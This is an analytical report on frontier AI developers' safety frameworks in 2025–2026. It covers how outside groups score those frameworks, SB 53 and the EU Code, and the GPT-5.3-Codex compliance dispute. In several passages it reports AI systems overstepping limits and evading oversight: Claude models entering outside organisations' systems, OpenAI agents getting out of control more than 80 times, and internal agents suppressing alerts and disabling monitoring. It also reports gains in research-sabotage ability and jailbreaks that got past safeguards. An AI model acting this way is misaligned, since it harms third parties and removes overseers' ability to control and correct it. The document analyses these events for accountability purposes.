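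The two triggers seem to explain different parts of the slowdown. OpenAI describes the two-week pause as time to strengthen its training systems after the breach. It held many Astra workloads longer because it required stricter security for a model that might have critical cyber abilities. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first.

That longer hold is probably the best example from 2026 of a capability threshold changing what a developer did. But the breach alone could have justified tighter security, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many workloads would have continued without the framework.

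Anthropic paused some evaluations and training even though no threshold required it to. After disclosing in July that its models had entered three outside organisations' systems, the company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused riskier training environments for several weeks. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* adds that some of these environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools when Anthropic announced the changes on 31 August.

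Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks and its promises to delay depend on competitors, so the company appears to have done more than the framework required. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two flaws in the models, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. The company assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

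A pause does not always improve safety. Anthropic's pause included outside testing, so for a time external evaluators learned less about the cyber abilities of its unreleased models. Stopping was still reasonable, because the break-ins had happened during tests of this kind.

No AI safety law clearly required either company to pause. SB 53 contains no rule requiring developers to stop. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, in the middle of these events, so some European influence is possible. But the break-ins, which both companies cited, are a much more direct explanation.

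It is harder to establish why OpenAI paused training again in September and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Preparedness Framework has no level above Critical, so no threshold separates this model from the original Astra, which OpenAI had released. The framework does require adequate safeguards for any model at that level, and OpenAI may have concluded that GPT-6.1 Astra's were not good enough. It may also have wanted to avoid another public incident so soon after the last one. A safety judgement inside the company is the most likely cause, but outsiders can't tell whether the framework forced the decision or OpenAI only used the framework's language to explain it.

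### Frameworks and legal deadlines

Companies have published or rewritten several frameworks close to legal deadlines, and the changes don't all point the same way.

| Document | Date | Nearest deadline | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's second framework | February 2025 | Paris summit, February 2025 (voluntary) | Looser on stopping: its protocols may depend on what others adopt |
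| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, second version | April 2025 | EU duties, 2 August 2025 | Mixed: clearer structure, but no persuasion category and a new clause about competitors |
| Google DeepMind's third framework | September 2025 | EU duties, 2 August 2025 | Stricter: adds manipulation and some internal use |
| Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Stricter: enforceable, and covers cyberattacks |
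| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | SB 53, 1 January 2026 | Looser on stopping |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | EU enforcement, 2 August 2026 | Mixed: counts smaller disasters, but has no instruction to halt |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | EU enforcement, 2 August 2026 | Looser: a narrower threshold for automated research |

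Dates by themselves prove little here. The 60 days before SB 53 took effect and the 60 days before EU enforcement began make up about a third of the year from 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026. Five of the documents in the table come from that year, and two of them fall into those periods, which is close to what chance would produce.

The documents' stated purposes are better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote a separate document for the new rules, and neither would have had much reason to otherwise. The rules seem to have widened the range of dangers that companies address in writing.

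A fuller framework doesn't guarantee better practice. xAI was among the companies that published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, but in the Future of Life Institute's index it fell from fourth to seventh and from a D to an F.

The institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. SB 53 didn't cause the earliest changes, because Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already tied parts of their frameworks to other developers' conduct by April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the law. It also didn't prevent the later changes, since it doesn't require developers to promise to pause.

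### Competition, reputation, liability and customers

Competition best explains the weaker promises. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its change, and OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's conditions also refer to other developers. All four companies loosened their promises, including Meta, the only one that has not signed the Code, so they were probably responding to something they share. Competition explains the pauses poorly, because a company that stops training while its rivals continue falls behind, as OpenAI later complained.

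Concern for reputation fits the pauses better, because they followed break-ins that had become public or were about to. Anthropic had a particular reason to avoid scandal. Ghaffary and Eastland report that on 1 June it announced it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, possibly as early as October. But staff who were simply alarmed by what their models had done would have wanted the same pauses. Developers protecting their reputation would act differently from those acting on conviction only when an incident is secret, and outsiders have no record of secret incidents.

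Liability may have mattered too. A company whose model breaks into someone else's servers could be sued even without an AI statute. The risk of a lawsuit can also discourage companies from making exact promises. That risk explains Anthropic's revision less well, because the promise to pause was in a voluntary policy that the company kept separate from its legal framework.

The evidence mostly suggests that customers push developers towards weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, many Fable 5 users complained that its safeguards blocked too much, and keeping their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks carried "real costs" with customers. A customer also went to court to end the suspension. Banks and hospitals may well ask developers for better security in private negotiations, but no such demand is known to have stopped a model in 2026.

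A law's effect would be easiest to isolate where it requires something that leading developers don't yet do. The White House accord has made Illinois's yearly audit requirement a less clear test, because six companies have now promised to use outside auditors or evaluators. Without the accord, a sudden rise in audits in 2028 would have been hard to attribute to anything but the Illinois law. Now an audit that year could result from the law, the accord or both.

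## How published frameworks are scored

Illinois won't require yearly audits until 2028, and under the White House accord each company and its auditor can agree on what to examine. For now, outsiders who want to compare developers' safety rules mostly have to read the frameworks. Several groups have done so and graded them.

### From a rubric to 780 scores

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, proposes an early version of the method. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Credibility and robustness concern whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Feasibility, compliance and empowerment concern whether the company is likely to follow it, and transparency and external scrutiny concern whether outsiders could tell. The paper doesn't grade any company with the rubric.

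Criteria this broad leave a lot to the grader. Two people can agree that a framework should be robust and still disagree about whether a promise to test models "regularly" is enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, replaced such criteria with a long checklist. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. (Stelling also led the earlier study that mapped company documents onto the EU's draft Code of Practice.)

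They scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores. For each score they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. The criteria come from a 2025 paper by Campos and colleagues that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: does the company look for known and unknown dangers, and does it work out how each could lead to harm?
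- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk does the company accept, and which test results trigger which safeguards?
- Risk treatment: what are the safeguards, what evidence is there that they work, and does the company keep monitoring them?
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who checks?

A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 25% means that the framework covers part of the criterion in little detail, and 75% means substantial detail with minor gaps. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will".

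The totals are low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scores highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%).

Some individual criteria are more informative than the totals. No company promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, and none set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive whose job is to oversee risk management. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model, with nine scoring at least 50%.

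A company with a low total can still be the best on one criterion. Cohere came last overall but has the clearest method for prioritizing risks. Amazon describes its security measures best, devoting nearly three pages to them and naming particular encryption standards. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### One criterion from quotation to total

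One criterion is whether a framework covers well-known risks, meaning the main dangers in the research literature. For a chatbot, these are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control. The passage that Stelling and colleagues quote from Amazon's framework refers to abilities "within specified risk domains that could cause severe public safety risks". Amazon sets thresholds in three such domains: weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. It scored 25% on this criterion, partly because it leaves out manipulation and loss of control.

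The score then passes through three layers of weights:

1. The criterion makes up half of a group on known risks. The other half asks whether the company justifies what it leaves out, and there Amazon got 0%. The group score is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 0 = 12.5%.
2. The group makes up 40% of risk identification. Amazon got 10% for looking for unknown risks, which has a weight of 20%, and 11% for modelling how risks lead to harm, which has a weight of 40%. The dimension score is 0.4 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 11 = 11.4%, or about 11%.
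3. Amazon's other three dimension scores are 16%, 23% and 22%. Its total is (11 + 16 + 23 + 22)/4 = 18%.

The 25% for known risks therefore contributes 25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 1.25 points to Amazon's total of 18. A score of 50%, the next step on the scale, would have added another 1.25 points. Microsoft has the same total as Amazon, and xAI and NVIDIA are only two points behind, so a few such judgements could reorder the middle of the ranking.

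The scorers also list nuclear and radiological weapons among the risks Amazon leaves out, although the title of Amazon's weapons threshold includes both. The threshold's details may be narrower than its title. Readers can at least notice the discrepancy, because the title appears beside the scorers' reasoning.

The weights can matter more than any single judgement. A policy on halting development or release when safeguards fall short makes up 20% of its group, which makes up 65% of risk analysis, which is a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore counts for 3.25% of the total score (0.2 × 0.65 × 0.25). Many people regarded the promise to pause as the core of Anthropic's policy, but Anthropic's 50% on this criterion added only about 1.6 points to its total. If it lost those points and none elsewhere, its total would drop to about 33%, level with OpenAI's.

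### The best practice among peers

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted the best practice found in any framework on each criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, is 51%, almost three times the median. A company can't easily object that one of these commitments is impractical when a rival has already made it.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
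|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 |

The 28% ceiling in the last row appears to be a mistake. The study's appendix lists ceilings of 23% and 48% for the two halves of risk analysis, with weights of 35% and 65%, which gives 0.35 × 23 + 0.65 × 48, or about 39%. OpenAI's score in this dimension is also 28%, so the calculation seems to have used the best single company's score instead of the best score on each criterion. With a ceiling of 39%, the gap is 22 points, and the overall ceiling rises from 51% to about 54%.

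Stelling and colleagues suggest that the large gap in governance reflects a problem of adoption, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors that AI companies could copy. They think the small gap in risk analysis may reflect a lack of good methods to adopt. Risk analysis still has the lowest ceiling and the smallest gap after the correction, so their explanation may be right. But companies could more than double the median there by copying one another, much more than the published figures imply.

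### Which versions the scores describe

The scores apply to documents from 2025, some of which are out of date. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Version 3.0 replaced it in February 2026 and made the promise to pause conditional. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so those ratings are a better starting point for a current ranking.

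SaferAI also chose not to score the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, because the older policy was more comprehensive. That makes sense for learning how Anthropic thinks about risk, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what California can enforce.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the scoring, and both lost points. In February 2025, xAI had committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August, it had dropped the commitment to outside testing and wrote that it "may" notify law enforcement.

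Google DeepMind's second framework named three internal councils that would review decisions, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerously fast AI research. Its third framework instead refers to an "appropriate governance function" and to acceleration compared with "historical rates". The third framework also added manipulation and some internal use, so Google DeepMind now covers more dangers but promises less about each. The companies may have had good reasons for these changes, but unlike Anthropic with its version 3.0, neither published a list of changes with an explanation.

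### The Future of Life Institute's grades

In its AI Safety Index, the institute grades companies on their conduct as well as their documents. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. The evidence, which runs to 3 June 2026, comes from public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades, so a company's framework counts for about a sixth of its overall grade.

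The table shows the results alongside SaferAI's. The last column uses the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | SaferAI total | Institute's grade for safety frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ (1.32) |
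| Z.ai | Not scored | D− | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | 16% | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not scored | F | F (0.33) |

(OpenAI has a C in the index's scorecard but a C+ in its text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so the company is right at the boundary.)

SaferAI scores only companies that have published a framework, whereas the institute's reviewers also graded four that hadn't. Two of those, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, got a D− because reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has a framework, got only a D. Either the reviewers thought very little of xAI's framework or they were lenient with the Chinese companies, but the published grades aren't enough to tell which.

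### Fixed and discretionary weights

SaferAI fixed its weights, so anyone can recalculate a total. The institute let its reviewers weight each indicator as they saw fit. Choosing one method over the other can change the order of companies with close scores, as with Meta and Google DeepMind.

In SaferAI's four dimensions, Meta scores 23%, 27%, 20% and 15%, and Google DeepMind scores 22%, 21%, 27% and 11%. With equal weights, Meta leads by 21.25% to 20.25%. If a reviewer who cares most about safeguards gives risk treatment, the third dimension, a weight of 40% and the others 20% each, Google DeepMind leads by 21.6% to 21.0%. The institute's reviewers also ranked Google DeepMind's framework above Meta's. A modest preference for safeguards would be enough to explain the difference, although the reviewers didn't calculate their grades this way.

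Discretion lets a reviewer respond to something that a checklist undervalues. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". On SaferAI's scale, Anthropic could lose at most 1.6 points on the criterion for halting for the same retreat, and none for its effect on other companies. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer thought the framework mediocre, or that some admired it and others thought it worthless.

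SaferAI and the institute both rate Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks the best, and xAI's the weakest of the five they both graded. They also agree that thresholds are seldom numerical and that independent oversight is weak. Their agreement is less reassuring because the institute took its four framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence that SaferAI supplied. The institute's reviewers did their own grading and also had newer documents, but if SaferAI's checklist leaves out something important, the index probably does too.

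### How far to trust the scores

Stelling and colleagues concede that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the group discussed differences until few were left. This process makes the scores consistent with one another, but readers can't tell how far apart independent scorers would have been. It would be more informative to have two teams score the same frameworks without conferring.

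The paper's main answer to this objection is that everything was published, including more than 100,000 words of reasoning. This openness is valuable, partly because it lets readers find slips. Anthropic's total is 34% in the main text and 35% in the appendix, and Meta's policy on halting gets 50% in one place and 75% in the other. Google DeepMind is praised in the appendix for naming the three councils but criticised in the main text for removing them. These slips don't change the broad picture, but differences of a few points between companies mean very little.

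The scores also reflect what a framework says, whether or not the company follows it. xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. A company could also satisfy a criterion by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it before release, or by hiring an auditor without the necessary expertise. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge these limits. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents, but the comparison seemed unfair because some companies publish much more than others. Research papers and system cards may also describe something a company did only once, while a framework is a commitment to keep doing it.

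Scoring only the published frameworks affects how companies compare. SaferAI, which scores this way, rates Google DeepMind and Meta almost equally, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other conduct, gave them 20% and 5% respectively. Meta's framework earns points for its unusually concrete scenarios of how a model could cause harm, even if the company does less safety work. Projects such as the Seoul Commitment Tracker separately check whether companies keep their promises.

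The institute covers more conduct, but it relies on what companies disclose and has to assume official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well a company protects its model weights, for example, because companies seldom reveal this. A few of its indicators also have little to do with safety practice. One records whether the company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. Both fall under information sharing, so they affect the overall grades but not the grades for frameworks.

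Scores also depend on the choice of benchmark. Aviation regulators can set a numerical limit on catastrophic failures because they have decades of data on aircraft and their parts. In several of its criteria, SaferAI asks AI companies for a similar limit, expressed as a probability multiplied by a severity. Every company scored zero on the fully numerical version. A company might reasonably reply that any figure it gave would be a guess, and that an invented number would not improve its framework.

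Stelling and colleagues say they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark to show how far AI companies are from what the public expects of other dangerous industries. They argue that AI companies may need to be even more careful than those industries, which learned from accidents, because an accident with a very capable model could be irreversible. They add that without a stated risk tolerance, nobody can see when a company quietly accepts more risk. These are good reasons to want a tolerance, but they don't make the probabilities easier to estimate. The criteria that every company fails lower all the totals without changing the order, so the objection applies to the claim that frameworks are poor and not to the ranking. The peer ceiling partly avoids the objection, since a company far below it promises less than other AI companies already do.

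Companies can also use a published checklist to decide what to write. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. G42 is an awkward case because SaferAI helped write its framework, which then came third. The researchers disclose this, and G42's framework contains specific promises, such as a yearly outside audit. But G42 doesn't build the most capable models, so it may never have to carry out its most expensive promises. The researchers mention this as one possible reason why smaller companies score well on some criteria.

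SB 53 gives companies the opposite incentive, because precise commitments are easier to enforce. Stelling and colleagues reply that legal exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. That is true, but a company's lawyers are likely to worry more about a lawsuit than about losing two points in a ranking. If so, companies will tend to keep their most impressive promises in voluntary documents, and graders who choose to score those documents will give them credit for those promises.

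### Scoring a law on the same scale

Someone could apply SaferAI's checklist to a statute. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU's Code and suggest that later work could match the two. The institute took a step towards this by showing its reviewers which provisions of the Code and the three state laws relate to each domain, but it offered these as background and told the reviewers to use their own judgement.

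Ziosi and colleagues compared five frameworks with international standards and described the shortcomings without scoring them. Their complaint about unexplained thresholds matches SaferAI's results, where no company scored above 50% for showing that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within its own limits. A comparison without scores can't produce a ranking, but it is easier to extend to laws. Risk management standards typically call for an organisation to decide which risks are acceptable before it assesses any. The Code comes closer to this than SB 53, which doesn't require developers to set criteria for acceptable risk.

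Assigning numerical scores is harder because a law sets a minimum, while a framework describes one company's plans. The fair method is to score the law on the least a company could do and still comply, since anything beyond that is the company's choice.

The table scores SB 53, the Code and Anthropic's policy on three of SaferAI's criteria. The Anthropic scores are SaferAI's and apply to version 2.2 of the policy. The scores for SB 53 and the Code are illustrative and did not come from SaferAI.

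| Criterion | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders repeat or carry out the tests of dangerous abilities | 10%: the developer must report how far outsiders took part, but the answer can be "not at all" | 75%: independent testers with detailed terms, apart from two exemptions | 50% |
| Development or release stops if safeguards fall short | 0%: no such rule | 50%: the company must reduce an unacceptable risk before it proceeds, but writes its own criteria | 50% |
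| The company shares its results with the authorities and the public | 50%: a public summary for each new model, but no fuller version for the state | 50%: a full report to the AI Office, but a public summary only if needed | 90% |
| Simple average | 20% | 58% | 63% |

Another scorer might give the Code 75% for stopping because it also mentions withdrawing a model, or give SB 53 10% because it requires developers to describe how they review their safeguards before extensive internal use. Either change would move an average by only a few points, and the large gap between SB 53 and the Code would remain.

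Anthropic's narrow lead over the Code shows why such a scale works poorly for laws. None of the 65 criteria covers what happens to a company that breaks a rule, or whether the company can drop a rule that becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's 50% for stopping was based on a promise that it made conditional nine months later. A company that has signed the Code can't rewrite it, and the European Commission can fine companies that breach the duties behind it.

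## How outsiders can check whether commitments are kept

A framework can score well even if the company that wrote it breaks its promises. Outsiders can check some of those promises from public documents, as long as they write down what the company promised before they look at what it did. Checking other promises requires records that only insiders, regulators or auditors can see.

### A checking procedure

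1. Save the version in force. Download the framework that applied on the day the company released the model, and note the date.
2. Extract each commitment. Copy the exact wording, including conditions such as "before external deployment".
3. Mark each commitment as testable or discretionary. A promise to publish a report every six months is testable. A promise of "appropriate" safeguards is discretionary.
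4. Name the evidence that would show a breach. Anyone who skips this step is likely to accept whatever the company happened to publish.
5. Compare the commitment with system cards, incident reports, company announcements and the findings of outside testers.
6. Record what remains unknown, and who could find out.

Commercial services can help outsiders track changes to what developers publish. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps dated copies of the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Each copy has a hash, a string of characters calculated from its content, which no longer matches if anyone alters the copy. The service recorded a new version on 4 September 2026, but OpenAI had only replaced a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident with one about GPT-6 Astra. A new hash is a reason to compare the two versions, but it doesn't by itself mean that a commitment has changed. Outsiders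 also have to save the framework itself, which is a separate PDF.

Outsiders can check many commitments only in part. If a company promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, outsiders can often establish whether it has any safeguards, but not whether they are sufficient. It helps to list these as two commitments.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the claim concerned safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

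Outsiders can easily tell which version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to GPT-5.3-Codex, because *Cyber Safety*, an OpenAI page for developers, links the model to the April 2025 version. Most of the evidence for checking whether OpenAI kept to that version is in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Commitment for a model at High in cybersecurity | Evidence of a breach | What OpenAI published | Result |
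|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse before outside release | A release without any | Descriptions of refusal training, automatic monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks | Safeguards exist; whether they are sufficient is discretionary |
| Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard | A theft, or a critical outside review | A general description | Unknown |
| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Wide internal use without them | A statement that the framework doesn't require them for this model | Disputed |

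OpenAI had safeguards against misuse, but the evidence on how well they worked is mixed. In 1,375 hours of searching, its testers found six universal jailbreaks, defined as methods that get past the monitoring system on all six sample requests. In another exercise they found 132 cases that the system should have blocked but didn't. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, partly because it expected to detect users who got past the safeguards. The framework sets no numerical threshold for this judgement, so these results can't prove a breach.

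The dispute is about the misalignment safeguards. In its table of thresholds, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, with no further condition. But the next column, which explains the danger, describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

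OpenAI's reply relies on that phrase. In the system card, OpenAI calls the framework's wording ambiguous and says it meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

This reading is possible, since it makes sense to require a safeguard only where the danger exists. But the condition isn't in the column of requirements, where a reader would look to see what OpenAI requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written ten months before the dispute, also took the requirement to apply at High in cybersecurity, though it added "probably". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode didn't find the wording ambiguous.

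Even if OpenAI is right about the wording, its case also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for this. Some of its own evidence suggests that the model had at least part of this ability. OpenAI saw "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks, and government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the model still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it.

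OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties differently. It could neither prove nor rule out that the model had reached High in cybersecurity, so it applied the High safeguards against misuse. It couldn't confidently rule out long-range autonomy either, but it treated that ability as absent. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards on either reading.

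The company monitored its internal use of the model only after the fact. In the same system card, it concedes that this monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to be considered adequate in a formal report on safeguards for internal use. This admission is unusually good evidence for outsiders because the company is reporting its own shortcoming.

On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading of the framework, but the public record falls short of proving that OpenAI broke SB 53. Four things are still unknown:

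- Whether OpenAI's internal use of the model was "large-scale". OpenAI's monitoring covered its internal use of Codex in general, which suggests wide use, but the published figures don't settle the question.
- Whether OpenAI had other misalignment safeguards that it didn't describe.
- Whether the model used more than 10^26 FLOP in training, as SB 53 requires for a frontier model.
- Which document was OpenAI's legal framework in February. It published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it now designates for that purpose, only in May. In the replies that Nolan reports, OpenAI argued about the meaning of the Preparedness Framework and didn't claim that it was unenforceable.

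California could answer all these questions by demanding documents. The Attorney General's office told Fortune it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No authority is known to have ruled on the claim.

OpenAI also promised in the system card to state its intended meaning more explicitly in a later version of the framework. If a company can explain on release day what an earlier promise meant, it doesn't need to revise the promise, and so avoids SB 53's duty to publish a justification for material changes.

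### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the new evidence that the Frontier Governance Framework sorts dangers into tiers, but OpenAI had published no tier for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

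The complaint is stronger for some dangers than for others. OpenAI has not yet defined tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to publish. For cyberattacks, the third tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so when OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical, readers could work out the tier themselves.

The legal document has three tiers for loss of control, but the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent threshold. The Midas Project has a good argument here even if OpenAI never promised to publish tiers. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, so either it did this for Astra and SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment, or it didn't and departed from its framework.

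OpenAI could reply that it promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and that it published relevant tests under other headings. For example, before releasing Astra, it tested whether the model would attack surrounding systems when a task was too hard. Whether such tests amount to a summary is a legal question, but readers can check whether they were published.

### California's lawsuit

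On 16 November California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists two claims in the suit, unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit doesn't rest mainly on SB 53, but a breach of that law could in principle support the unfair competition claim, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models. Like a watchdog, the state is comparing the company's promises with its conduct, but the state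 also has the power to demand evidence.

The Attorney General's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. The complaint then revealed that OpenAI had told the office of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of autonomous agents during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that the number doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. An outsider who relied on system cards and press reports would have counted only a few of them, so a lack of publicly reported incidents is weak evidence that a company kept a promise about control.

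The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. These demands could cost the company far more than the penalties.

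An OpenAI spokesperson objected that California's suit singles out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. In February, OpenAI had used its internal monitoring as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. The later discovery shows that the disputed safeguards address a real danger, but it doesn't prove a breach in February, since other models may have been responsible.

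### Checking many companies at once

Researchers can apply the same procedure to a whole industry. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight voluntary commitments of 2023 into a detailed rubric and scores sixteen companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%.

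The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54% (17 × 16/5). A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it also scores zero, so a zero doesn't necessarily mean poor security. The researchers concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

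The Seoul Commitment Tracker monitors the promises companies made at the 2024 summit. The easiest to check is the promise to publish a safety framework. According to METR's list, six of the sixteen original signatories had still not done so in December 2025. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk is intolerable is much harder to check, because each company decides what is intolerable.

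These results describe 2025. The Future of Life Institute has graded nine companies more recently, but its grades cover a wider range of conduct and aren't comparable with the White House scores. The institute credits Anthropic with commitments to outside audits but urges it to reverse its change on pausing and restore the credibility of its promises. The institute's evidence predates the Hugging Face breach.

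### Who can see more than the public

| Who checks | What they can inspect | What they can publish | What they can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchdogs and journalists | Public documents and leaks | Almost anything | Nothing |
| External evaluators, such as METR | What the company shows them | What their agreement allows | Nothing |
| British and US government institutes | Models, often before release | Findings, within their agreements | Nothing |
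| Embedded evaluators | Potentially internal models and records | Depends on the terms | Nothing |
| EU AI Office | Full reports on models, and models on request | Little, because of confidentiality | Answers and access, backed by fines |
| California's Attorney General | Documents it obtains by subpoena | Court filings | Documents, and changes if a court agrees |
| Employees | What they see at work | Protected reports to authorities | Nothing |
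| Auditors in Illinois, from 2028 | Records of whether the developer followed its procedures | An audit report | Nothing themselves, though the law requires the audit |

External evaluators can discover things that a company missed or would rather not emphasise. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex was much better at sabotaging AI research than earlier models. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI made such an argument when it claimed the model lacked long-range autonomy. Apollo's tests were short and used a simple simulated setting, so they don't show that the model could sabotage OpenAI unnoticed. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the warning in its system card, but it also decided how to summarise the results.

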